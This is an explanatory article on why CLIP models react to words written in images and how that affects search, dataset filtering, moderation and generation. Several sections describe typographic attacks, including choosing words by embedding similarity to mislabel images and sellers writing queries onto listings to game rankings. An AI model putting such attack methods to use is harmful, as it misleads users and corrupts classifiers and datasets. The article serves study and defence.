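# Misleading text inside images in CLIP-based search, data filtering, moderation and image generation

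## What is CLIP, and why does it respond to words in a picture?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first version in 2021, and the name now also covers the many models other groups have since trained to the same design. Engineers use the score in image search, dataset filters, moderation tools and image generators. The score responds both to what a picture shows and to in-image text, which is any text visible in the picture, such as a caption, shop sign, watermark, logo or note stuck to a piece of fruit. When the words don't match what the picture shows, a system that relies on the score can return, label, keep, flag or draw the wrong thing.

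### Two encoders and one score

One of the two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers. The text encoder does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, map both lists into a shared space with a linear projection and scale each one to length 1. The resulting vector is the *embedding* of the picture or the text. The *CLIP score* is the cosine similarity between an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $t$, and because both have length 1 it is simply their dot product:

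$$s = u \cdot t$$

The score can range from −1 to 1, but genuine pairs score well below 1. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured a mean score of about 0.32 for text-free images in LAION-2B, a public collection of roughly two billion web images with their captions.

To train the encoders, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and set a matching task. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768, and computes the score of every image with every caption. Of the $N^2$ combinations only $N$ are real. Training raises the scores of the real pairs and lowers the rest by minimising this loss:

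$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot t_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha\, u_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha\, u_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image $i$ among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the true image for caption $i$ among all the images. The factor $\alpha$ is a learned scale that starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues cap it at 100 to keep training stable. At a scale of 100, a caption that scores just 0.03 above another is about 20 times as probable.

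### Why reading lowers the loss

Any feature of the image that helps the model distinguish the right caption from the other 32,767 lowers the loss, since the formula does not refer to objects or scenes.

If a book cover's caption is the book's title, probably no other caption in the batch contains those words. An image encoder that carries the letters from the pixels into the embedding can therefore pick out the caption without representing the cover illustration. Lin and colleagues use the term *parrot caption* for a caption that repeats at least one word written in its image. They found that about 60% of the LAION-2B images that contain text have one.

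The loss also does little to make the model learn the illustration once it can match the image to its caption by reading the text. For a single image, the gradient on the true pair's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption. If reading alone brings $p$ to 0.99, the gradient is about a hundredth of its size at the start of training.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested this directly by adding a meaningless identifier to both the images and their captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the altered pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, on them from scratch. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifier and suppressed other information in the captions. Two existing countermeasures only partly helped. The experimenters controlled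 exactly what each image and its captions had in common, so this is good evidence about the loss. It is weaker evidence about how far the same thing happens on the open web, where captions repeat some of the words in some of the images.

CLIP's loss alone can teach an image encoder to read. In *CLIPPO*, Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) removed the text encoder, drew every caption onto a blank image, and trained one image encoder on both halves of each pair with CLIP's loss. The model correctly labelled 61.4% of the images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark of object categories, with no training on its labels. A conventional two-encoder model trained on the same data reached 65.1% with about twice as many parameters. Because CLIPPO was deliberately trained on captions drawn as pixels and OpenAI's CLIP was not, the experiment doesn't show how much reading an encoder learns from ordinary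 web images.

Alec Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read, according to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) later measured this ability with pictures of 20,000 nonsense strings, random letters that CLIP had most likely never seen. Given a picture of one string, CLIP found the matching string among the 20,000 about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. So the image encoder can recognize spelling even when the letters have no meaning.

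The image encoder also links written words to their meanings. In a second test, Materzyńska and colleagues used only the image encoder to match photographs of scenes with pictures of the scenes' names, for instance a playground with the printed word "playground". It chose the right word out of 365 about 16% of the time, compared with 0.3% for guessing. OpenAI described a single unit inside CLIP that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that this overlap arises because signs and product labels tend to sit right next to the things they name.

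A written word in an image can therefore raise the score by matching either the letters in the text or the idea behind them. When Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds, the pictures scored an average of 0.317 with their own words in OpenAI's CLIP. This is about the same as the 0.32 that web images containing no text score with their full captions.

### Words that agree, words that wander, words that contradict

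Much of the text in images matches what the image shows. A stop sign has the word "stop" on it, and a logo may be the only thing that distinguishes one brand's shoe from another's. Lin and colleagues treat logos and slogans as part of the concept itself, and a model that could not read them would perform worse. But when the text and the visual content agree, a high score doesn't show whether the encoder responded to the shoe or to the name on it.

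Other text is irrelevant, such as watermarks or the name "EMILY" printed on a bag, both examples from Lin and colleagues. This kind of text can lower the score between an image and its caption, and some images in LAION-2B score higher once it is removed. Relevance depends on the user, because the name "EMILY" doesn't matter to someone looking for handbags in general but may be what someone shopping for a personalised gift wants.

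Text that contradicts the picture is rarer in ordinary photographs, but anyone can add it with pen and paper. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note that read "iPod" (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). This is a *typographic attack*, in which someone places words in an image so that a model responds to them instead of the visual content. Such attacks still work on models newer than the first CLIP models. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) found that handwritten sticky notes cut accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average across 99 models.

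### The image embedding as a sum of two parts

A rough approximation makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose that the embedding of a picture is a visual part plus a written part, scaled back to length 1:

$$u \approx \frac{a\,v + b\,w}{\lVert a\,v + b\,w\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the direction that the picture would have without its words, $w$ is the direction of the words alone, and $a$ and $b$ are their weights. The score with a text $t$ is then

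$$s \approx \frac{a\,(v\cdot t) + b\,(w\cdot t)}{\lVert a\,v + b\,w\rVert}$$

Westerhoff and colleagues' dataset pairs a clock with the word "taxi", written on a note beside it. The following numbers for such a photograph are invented. The visual part scores 0.30 with the text "clock", the written part scores 0.32 with "taxi", every other similarity is zero, and $a$ is fixed at 1.

| Weight of the written part, $b$ | Score with "clock" | Score with "taxi" |
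|---|---|---|
| 0 (no note) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Putting a note with the word "taxi" on a clock raises the picture's score for "taxi" and lowers its score for "clock", although the clock itself has not changed. The score for "clock" falls because CLIP scales each embedding to a fixed length, so anything the word adds reduces the share that comes from the clock's appearance.

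Some evidence supports treating the embedding this way. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced information about the text in an image to a small set of attention heads, components whose outputs the network literally adds to its running summary of the image. Materzyńska and colleagues found that 64 of CLIP's 512 dimensions were enough to hold its spelling ability.

The approximation breaks down in several places. One is that the two parts overlap. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection to discard spelling, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so at least some of what they discarded was visual information. To the extent that the word "taxi" and the sight of a taxi share a direction, the embedding also does not record which of the two was in the picture, so the embedding of a clock labelled "taxi" becomes more similar to that of a taxi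 labelled "clock".

The weights are not constants either. Lin and colleagues found that large text does not usually bring a higher score and that small text can dominate it, so $b$ does not simply grow with the area the words cover. This may be partly because of how the encoder pools its information. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the last step of one CLIP design as a weighted sum over positions in the image, with weights that depend on the image, so adding a word changes how much everything else contributes. A sum with fixed weights is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

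### Five uses of the score, and what the same word does in each

Systems use CLIP's embeddings to rank images, pick the best label, apply a threshold, feed a trained classifier, or follow a gradient when generating images. A picture of a clock with a misleading note on it causes a different problem in each use.

An image search engine scores many images against one text query and sorts them by score, so the clock's rank depends on the other pictures in the collection. At $b$ = 0.5 the clock scores 0.14 for the query "taxi", and any real taxi in the collection will probably score higher. But its score for "clock" has dropped from 0.30 to 0.27, so it may now rank below hundreds of clocks without notes. At larger values of $b$ it begins to appear among the taxis. The damage grows with the collection, because a user looks only at the top of the list and a few pictures with the right words can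 fill it.

Labelling reverses the comparison made in search by scoring many candidate texts against one image and choosing the highest. Researchers call this *zero-shot classification* when the model has had no training on those particular labels. The denominator is now the same for every candidate, so the general loss of score that hurt the clock in search doesn't affect which label wins. The label changes only if the written part favours a wrong candidate strongly enough, which in the invented example happens once $b$ passes about 0.94. A note reading "taxi" has much less effect if no candidate is close to that word, as when the choices are "clock", "lamp" and "vase". Once the label does change, the model's confidence in it can be high. At CLIP's maximum scale, the gap of 0.014 in the last row of the table becomes odds of about 4 to 1.

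A threshold filter compares one image with one text and keeps or drops the pair based on its absolute score. LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to drop pairs that scored below 0.28. With $b$ at 0.5, the clock still gets the right label, but its score of 0.27 with the caption "clock" would exclude it from the dataset. Irrelevant words can therefore get an image dropped even when they don't change its label. Words that match the caption can have the opposite effect. When Lin and colleagues covered up the text in LAION-2B images, the mean score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, while covering random patches of similar shape lowered it to 0.326. The words themselves therefore added about 0.03 on average, which is enough to lift a pair with a poor visual match above the threshold. A moderation tool that flags images above a set similarity to a harmful description is prone to both errors.

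Some systems replace the text encoder with a small classifier trained on the image embeddings. This is often a *linear probe*, which adds up the components of the embedding using learned weights. Those weights take the place of $t$. A written word then affects the result to the extent that it moves the embedding along a direction the classifier has learned, and the word need not name a category. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports examples from a linear probe for ImageNet. The word "trash", written over less than 8% of the pixels, caused the probe to classify 95.4% of test images as waste containers. "Meow" produced the label "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and a string of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Goh and colleagues had searched for words that worked, so these rates are a poor guide to the effect of a randomly chosen word. The examples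 still show that a list of forbidden category names would be a weak defence, because it would leave out words like "meow".

Following a gradient is the only one of the five uses that changes the picture. In *CLIP guidance*, an image generator starts from something random and adjusts it step by step to raise the picture's score with a prompt. Writing the prompt into the picture raises the score, so the optimisation may well do that even without a misleading photograph or an attacker. Materzyńska and colleagues guided the image generator VQGAN in this way and found letters from the prompt among the shapes in its pictures for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police".

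## When does a written word change a zero-shot label?

A word written in an image changes the zero-shot label when it puts a wrong label's score above the right label's. The change in scores must be larger than the original gap between the two labels, and the size of that gap explains much of what researchers have measured.

### From scores to a label

To label a picture with CLIP, a user puts each candidate label into a template to get text such as "a photo of a dog". Some wordings work better than others, so users often average the embeddings from many templates. *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 80 templates from OpenAI's original CLIP paper, averaged each label's 80 embeddings and scaled each average to length 1.

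The picture then has a CLIP score $s_k$ with each label $k$, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha s_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

The scale $\alpha$ is the learned factor from CLIP's training loss. Some papers write it as $1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature. The system outputs the label with the highest probability, which is always the label with the highest score. A different scale would make the probabilities more or less extreme but would never change which label the system outputs.

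Take a photograph of a dog with two candidate labels, "dog" and "pizza". The scores in this table are invented, and $\alpha$ is 100.

| Photograph | Score with "dog" | Score with "pizza" | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No writing | 0.27 | 0.18 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| "Pizza" written on it | 0.27 | 0.29 | 12% | 88% |
| The same, if the word also lowers the "dog" score | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2% | 98% |

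Without the word, "dog" leads by 0.09. Multiplying by 100 gives 9, and $e^9$ is about 8,100, so the odds are about 8,100 to 1 in favour of "dog". With the word, "pizza" leads by 0.02, so the odds are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "pizza". The third row also includes the drop in the right label's score caused by the embedding's fixed length.

Real scores fall in a similarly narrow band. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, compared objects in a simulated home with the name of a target object. The target scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and everything else scored between 0.17 and 0.25. An illustration by Westerhoff and colleagues shows a clock with the word "taxi" beside it, which gets the label "taxi" with a probability of 87.6%. At a scale of 100, that probability corresponds to a score lead of only about 0.02.

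### Why the list of candidates matters

The softmax compares only the labels on the list, so a written word has less effect when no label is close to it. The length of the list matters less than whether it contains such a label. If a user adds 98 labels to "dog" and "pizza", and each new label scores 0.20, the probability of "pizza" falls only from 88% to 87%. A long list is riskier than a short one mainly because it is more likely to contain a label close to the written word.

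A written word can change the label even when it isn't on the list of candidates, because the writing moves the embedding of the whole image and so changes every candidate's score. Suppose the labels are "dog" and "restaurant", and the word "pizza" lowers the first score from 0.27 to 0.24 and raises the second from 0.17 to 0.25 (these numbers are invented too). The output is now "restaurant" with a probability of 73%, although that word appears nowhere in the picture. A label that is merely spelled like the written word may also be chosen. Cao and colleagues show a picture of a duck with "goose" written on it, which CLIP can also confuse with the meaningless label "goase".

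Some test results show how often a model chose the written word rather than another wrong label. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five CLIP models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words on them. The smallest model labelled 56.3% of the photographs correctly, gave the written word as the label for 30.8%, and gave another wrong label for the remaining 12.9%. It would have mislabelled some of that last group even without the writing, so 12.9% is an upper limit on how often the writing caused this model to choose a wrong label other than the written word.

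### ImageNet-Atr

Cao and colleagues at Apple built a much larger test called ImageNet-Atr. It contains all 50,000 images from ImageNet's evaluation set, each with the name of a wrong class written on it. To choose the names, they ran OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on 1% of the images and recorded which wrong class it predicted most often for each of the 1,000 true classes. If the model made no errors on a class, they used the class whose name had the most similar text embedding. They then wrote the chosen name at a random position on every image of the class.

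The second rule probably determined most of the words. One percent of 50,000 images is 500, and at the model's usual accuracy of 68% that sample would contain about 160 errors. The recorded errors could therefore have determined the word for at most about 160 classes. For the other classes, "most confusable" means that CLIP's text encoder gives the two names similar embeddings.

These are the results for models trained on ordinary web data, including images with text:

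| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.35% | 31.65% | 36.7 |
| LAION CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 66.99% | 29.35% | 37.6 |
| Apple's own CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.9 |
| Apple's own CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 75.99% | 41.50% | 34.5 |

OpenAI's model lost more than half of its correct labels. LAION's model lost slightly more, even though Cao and colleagues chose the words using OpenAI's model, so the test doesn't just exploit quirks of OpenAI's model. Apple's larger model scored higher than its smaller one on both sets but lost about as many points.

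Written letters also cover part of the picture, which could reduce accuracy even in a model that can't read, but this seems to explain little of the loss. Cao and colleagues trained a model only on images without text, and writing on the test images lowered its accuracy by only about two points, from 70.77% to 68.78%.

The choice of words makes the test harder than an everyday label or sign would. If CLIP already finds two classes hard to tell apart, the wrong one scores only slightly below the right one, so a small shift from the writing can change the label. A random word would probably change fewer labels.

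### Matching the word to the image

In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) studied how much the effect varies by word and by image. They wrote each of the 579 single-word ImageNet class names on each of 30,940 images that an open CLIP model had labelled correctly, for about 18 million combinations. Each word appeared eight times on the image, in yellow.

The weakest word became the label on fewer than 5% of the images, and the strongest on more than 20%.

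Success also depended on the image. The more probable the correct label was before the attack, the less often a word changed it. Attacks also worked better when the word's text embedding was already similar to the embedding of the unaltered image, for weak and strong words alike. Both results fit the softmax calculation. When the correct label has a very high probability, every wrong label scores much lower. And since the attack words were class names, a word whose embedding is similar to the image's is a wrong label that already has a high score.

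Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to mislabel many images without repeating a word, which a person or program checking uploads might notice. They drew five sets of 579 images and gave each image in a set a different one of the 579 words. Choosing the most similar unused word for each image raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment, though they don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Giving the strongest words to the images with the most confident labels worked about as well as random assignment. So when an attacker can use each word only once, a word's similarity to the image seems to matter more than its average strength.

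Some of the best matches are obvious, like "ballplayer" for a picture of a baseball. Others are not, like "lycaenid" (a kind of butterfly) for a dragonfly and "sidewinder" (a kind of snake) for a pizza. All three words changed the label. A person trying to guess which words would change the label of a given picture would probably miss "sidewinder".

Matched words also misled InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, more than random words did. Wang and colleagues wrote the word once, at the top of the image, and had the model choose between the correct label and the written one. Random words reduced its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and matched words reduced it from 63% to 39%. The attacker chose the words using CLIP and had no access to InstructBLIP.

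In the CLIP experiments, the labels of some images changed to a class other than the written one, even though the written class was one of the options. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the meaning of the words caused these errors or the words were just a visual distraction. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of the errors, because eight yellow words cover a fair amount of a small picture.

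### Measurements from 2026

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five open CLIP models, all a few years old and trained on LAION-2B. The models' accuracy averaged 81.5% on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four sets of images with misleading words. The lowest figure deserves less weight because it comes from only 180 photographs, and the group's other 2026 paper gives results that average 51.3% for what appear to be the same five models. The drops broadly agree with the average loss of 26 points that Westerhoff and colleagues found across 99 models, in a test where the only candidates were the object and the written word.

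One of the four sets uses random words, which makes it a useful comparison with ImageNet-Atr. Liu and colleagues took images from 100 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to add the name of another class in a realistic style. On average, the five models labelled 57.7% of these images correctly and gave the written word for 34%. Their accuracy was roughly 24 points lower than on ordinary photographs, compared with losses of 33 to 38 points on ImageNet-Atr. A smaller loss is expected when the words aren't chosen for their similarity to the right answer. But the tests also differ in their models, the number of classes and the look of the text, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the choice of words.

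### Wrong labels in automatically annotated data

Researchers also use zero-shot CLIP to label large image collections for later use. *Exploiting the relationship between visual and textual features in social networks* (2021) describes an attempt to label 100,000 social media images by type of place. The researchers accepted a label only if its probability was at least 0.5, which left 15,308 labelled images in the first run. They attributed some errors to a lack of suitable labels on the list and others to signs or posters that may have confused CLIP, such as a club's illuminated sign. They did not count the errors caused by signs or test whether covering a sign corrected the label, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

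A cut-off of this kind offers limited protection, since the dog labelled "pizza" with a probability of 88% would easily pass it. The method in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) is stricter, and keeps only a fixed number of the best-matching images for each description, such as "red hair". This removes many doubtful cases, but an image with "red hair" printed on it might still rank near the top because of those words. I infer this from how the score works, and the paper reports no test of it.

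Iranmanesh and Liu's experiment in a simulated home offers direct evidence that a stored labeling error can cause mistakes later. A robot had to find an object and carry it to another place, and the researchers put a sticker with the object's name along its route. They had added CLIP to the robot's software because its original detector doesn't respond to writing. When CLIP mistook the sticker for the target, the software saved that label in a 3D map of the home. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs. In several runs, it explored elsewhere first and then came back for the sticker using only the map. The experiment measured an error spreading through a robot's map rather than through a training dataset.

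There is also evidence that wrong labels in a dataset harm the models trained on it, though it doesn't cover errors caused by writing in images. In experiments with labels from image captions, *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) found that accuracy dropped significantly when 10% of the labels were wrong, even after accounting for dataset size. The type of error mattered as well as the number. Labels from a CLIP model produced better classifiers than labels from captions, although the two sets were about equally accurate.

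Each step in this chain is plausible, but none of these studies follows a written word from an image to a wrong label, then into a dataset and a newly trained model. The closest result is from Westerhoff and colleagues, who found that a model trained on image-text pairs chosen by CLIP score was more easily misled by writing than one trained on the unfiltered pool.

Label errors caused by writing may be worse than random ones. The same word tends to push images towards the same label, so a model trained on these labels could learn to treat the word as a sign of that class. Checking the labels with CLIP may not help much. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) proposes using models like CLIP to find wrong labels, but a checker that responds to the same writing could approve the label that the writing caused.

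The number of labels that are wrong because of writing depends on how often an image contains a word that contradicts its content. Cao and colleagues found text in about 40% of their web images, but much of that text will agree with the picture or be irrelevant to the labels. Suppose 2% of images carry the name of a wrong class, and the writing changes the label in half of those cases, roughly as it did on ImageNet-Atr. Then about 1% of all labels would be wrong. These errors would be hard to notice if they were spread evenly over 1,000 equally common classes, but if they all fell into ten of the classes, about half of the images given those ten labels would be mislabeled.

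## Why can a search for "cat" return pictures of the word "cat"?

A search engine built on CLIP ranks pictures by their CLIP score with the query. A card printed with the word "cat" can score as high for the query "cat" as a photograph of a cat, and sometimes higher, so the card can come first in the results.

### From a query to a ranked list

Before anyone searches, the engine runs the image encoder on every picture in the collection and stores the embeddings. For each query, it runs the text encoder on the query, compares the result with the stored embeddings, and returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest. Large collections usually need an approximate nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds most of the closest embeddings without checking them all.

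Some other models process the picture and the query together, so they have to run again on every picture for each new query. *ViSTA* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls this impractical for large collections. CLIP avoids this problem because the search engine computes one embedding per picture before any query arrives. The engine doesn't process the pixels again at search time, so it can't check whether a high score for "cat" came from a cat or from the written word.

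Here is a ranked list for the query "cat", with invented scores:

| Rank | Picture | Score with "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White card with the word "cat" | 0.32 |
| 2 | Close-up of a cat | 0.29 |
| 3 | Cat in a shop window under a large sign | 0.27 |
| 4 | Cat asleep in a furnished room | 0.25 |
| 5 | White card with the word "gat" | 0.24 |
| 6 | Dog | 0.20 |

The card's score is close to the average in OpenAI's CLIP for pictures of single words paired with their own text. The photographs probably score lower because "cat" describes only part of what they show, while the card shows just the word.

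A small difference in average score can have a large effect on the first page of results. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs of cats, whose scores average 0.26, and 50 cards with the word "cat", whose scores average 0.31. Suppose also that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. About two photographs and eight cards would then score above 0.33, so the cards would take roughly eight of the top ten places even though they make up only 0.5% of the pictures.

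### PicCollage's fix

PicCollage's 2021 *Distillation of CLIP model and other experiments* is an early account of this fault in a company's own search. Engineers at PicCollage, which makes a photo-collage app, tested CLIP on some of the app's content. A search for "cat" returned both pictures of cats and pictures containing the word "cat" or something similar, and CLIP tended to score the pictures with text higher. A picture of the word "Gat" also scored well for "cat". Since "gat" has nothing to do with cats, that match must come mostly from the spelling.

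The engineers knew of an earlier solution that changed the wording of the prompt, but doubted it would suit a search engine, because users type their own queries. An engine could add words to each query automatically, but they don't discuss this. They looked instead for a direction in the embedding space along which the amount of text in a picture varies while its other content stays the same. They tried two methods of finding this direction, which gave similar results, and describe only the one they used.

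That method starts with a set of pictures with text and a set without. The engineers trained a linear probe on the CLIP embeddings to tell the two sets apart. Its 512 weights for the answer "contains text" form a vector $b$, which PicCollage calls the "textness bias". The engine adds a multiple of this vector to the query's embedding $t$ before comparing it with each picture's embedding $u_i$:

$$s_i' = \frac{(t + \lambda b)\cdot u_i}{\lVert t + \lambda b\rVert}$$

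The denominator is the same for every picture, so the ranking depends only on

$$t\cdot u_i + \lambda\,(b\cdot u_i)$$

The first term is the original CLIP score, and $b\cdot u_i$ measures how much the picture resembles pictures with text. A negative $\lambda$ therefore lowers the rank of pictures that contain text, and a positive one raises it. The engine doesn't have to embed any picture again.

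PicCollage also tried adding the vector to the picture embeddings and found this much less effective. This is probably because adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every dot product with the query by the same amount, $\lambda\,(b\cdot t)$, which doesn't change the order. The ranking can change only because the engine then rescales each altered embedding to length 1.

PicCollage searched for "beach" and "halloween" with $\lambda$ set to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and displayed the top ten results for each value. The preference for pictures with text grew as $\lambda$ rose for both queries, but PicCollage did not count how many relevant pictures each setting gained or lost.

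Some loss is likely, because $b$ responds to the presence of text and ignores whether the text matches the query. The next table applies $\lambda = -1$ to the earlier list, again with invented values:

| Picture | Original score | $b\cdot u_i$ | New score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a cat | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Cat asleep in a furnished room | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 2 |
| White card with the word "cat" | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 3 |
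| Dog | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Cat in a shop window under a large sign | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 5 |
| White card with the word "gat" | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 6 |

The card with the word "cat" drops from first place to third, as intended. But the picture of the cat in the shop window now ranks below a dog because there is a sign above the cat. A smaller penalty would avoid this but leave the card nearer the top, so the best value of $\lambda$ depends on the collection and the query.

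In a separate experiment, PicCollage's engineers accidentally removed most of CLIP's reading ability while making a model small enough for a phone. They trained a smaller image encoder to imitate CLIP's, using a set that grew to more than 800,000 pictures. PicCollage attributes the loss of reading ability to a shortage of pictures containing text in that set. The new encoder also did worse in other ways. A search for "white cat" returned cats with something white elsewhere in the picture, and a search for "Xmas" no longer returned the original model's mix of Christmas trees, Santa hats and cakes. These other losses may be unrelated to reading, since the new encoder was smaller and was trained on far fewer pictures than CLIP's.

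### Searches that need the words

When someone searches for a photograph of a particular restaurant, the name over the door may be the only thing that distinguishes the right picture from hundreds of similar ones. *StacMR* (Mafla, Rezende and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of search into a task called scene-text-aware cross-modal retrieval, in which a system has to match captions with pictures using both what a picture shows and the words visible in it.

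Their dataset, COCO-Text Captioned, has 10,683 photographs with legible English text and five captions each. The caption writers weren't told to mention the text, and only 1,738 of the photographs (16%) have a caption that shares a word with it. Mafla and colleagues built two test sets from the dataset. CTC-1K has 1,000 photographs whose text shares a word with a caption, and CTC-5K adds 4,000 whose text doesn't.

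None of the systems in this table is a CLIP model. They get the words from separate text-recognition software or human transcriptions. The figures are Recall@1 for finding a picture from its caption, the percentage of captions for which the right picture comes first.

| System | CTC-1K | CTC-5K |
|---|---|---|
| Visual content only (VSRN) | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| In-image text only (VSE++ text encoder) | 10.0 | 1.6 |
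| Plain average of visual and text embeddings (VSRN) | 18.6 | 6.4 |
| Weighted sum of scores, 80% visual and 20% text | 26.5 | 12.9 |
| STARNet, trained to combine the two | 31.5 | 17.1 |
| ViSTA-S, a later model | 36.7 | 20.0 |

The plain average did worse than visual content alone, even on the photographs whose text shares a word with a caption. This matters for CLIP, which also puts visual and written information into a single embedding, with a balance that doesn't depend on the query. Keeping two separate scores and giving the text a small weight worked better on CTC-1K. On CTC-5K, this weighted sum still scored 1.3 points below the visual system, though Mafla and colleagues describe it as matching. They conclude that a system should use scene text selectively, and their model STARNet learns from examples how to combine it with the visual content.

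Cheng and colleagues designed ViSTA to work on pictures with and without text. One transformer processes the picture and another processes the recognised words. In the last few layers, the two transformers exchange information only through a shared "fusion token", a vector that both can read and update. If the text-recognition software finds no text, ViSTA uses the embedding from the picture alone.

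ViSTA scored 36.7 in Recall@1 for finding a picture from a caption on CTC-1K, 5.2 points above STARNet. Scene text accounts for less than half of that lead, since ViSTA scored 34.6 without it. The text helped more with finding a caption from a picture, where it raised Recall@1 from 47.0 to 52.5.

Training the visual part separately was important. ViSTA's training loss has one term for the picture alone and one for the picture combined with the words in it. When Cheng and colleagues removed the picture-only term, the CTC-1K score fell from 36.7 to 30.3, which is lower than the model's score without scene text.

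### Writing titles on products

Online sellers usually supply a title along with their photographs. In *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, Jenq and Shen (2025) make deliberate use of CLIP's response to written words by drawing each product's title onto its photograph before the image encoder processes it. When the text is too long, a language model first shortens the title, description and other details to the length of a title. Shoppers still see the original photograph.

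The experiments used three datasets from a large e-commerce platform: 139,567 sneakers, 48,075 handbags and 400,683 basketball trading cards, with between 1,127 and 2,000 queries each. Each query is another photograph with its own title and one correct match, which a person picked. The method draws the title onto both the query and product photographs, so two photographs can match because the same words appear in both.

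When the system compared only photographs, the gains were large. For sneakers, the written titles raised the share of queries with the correct product in first place from 21.9% to 27.9% with OpenAI's CLIP, and from 45.5% to 75.2% with SigLIP, a similar model from Google. But this compares a system that has the titles with one that doesn't. A fairer baseline gives both systems the title as ordinary text and adds its embedding to the photograph's. The change from drawing the title on the photograph as well is then much smaller:

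| Model | Sneakers | Handbags | Trading cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 70.1% → 71.8% | 22.9% → 25.2% | 54.4% → 59.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 80.4% → 81.3% | 24.4% → 29.6% | 81.3% → 84.2% |
| SigLIP | 76.8% → 80.1% | 30.4% → 33.2% | 83.5% → 86.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 64.4% → 46.1% | 7.6% → 12.8% | 22.1% → 24.2% |

For the first three models, the gain is about 1 to 5 points. SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, fell by 18 points on sneakers, which doesn't fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. It did best on all three datasets with the titled photograph alone, reaching 66.4%, 23.9% and 59.5%. Jenq and Shen suggest that changes in SigLIP 2's training may have altered how its image and text embeddings line up, but they have no firm evidence for this.

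They also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, two image encoders trained without captions. Written titles changed those models' results by at most about 2 points in either direction. So the benefit seems to depend on training with text, not just on two pictures containing similar marks.

Text size also mattered. With SigLIP and only the titled photographs, larger text had an advantage of up to 15 percentage points over smaller text. Colour and position made little difference for most models.

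Matching words raise the score both in PicCollage users' searches and in Jenq and Shen's system. This helps Jenq and Shen's system because the words identify the product. The experiments don't test short typed queries or titles that a seller has written to mislead.

### Deliberate rank manipulation

Anyone who can add a picture to a searchable collection could try to raise its rank by writing a likely query on it. Sellers have an obvious motive to do this. *C3H* (2026) considers a seller who edits the picture and text of one listing to reach more users, and describes such editing as a standard feature of large shopping platforms. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar seller who knows nothing about how the model works inside. Both papers target AI systems that recommend or choose products, and the second uses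 image changes that people can't see, so neither shows how much writing a query on a picture would raise its rank in a CLIP search.

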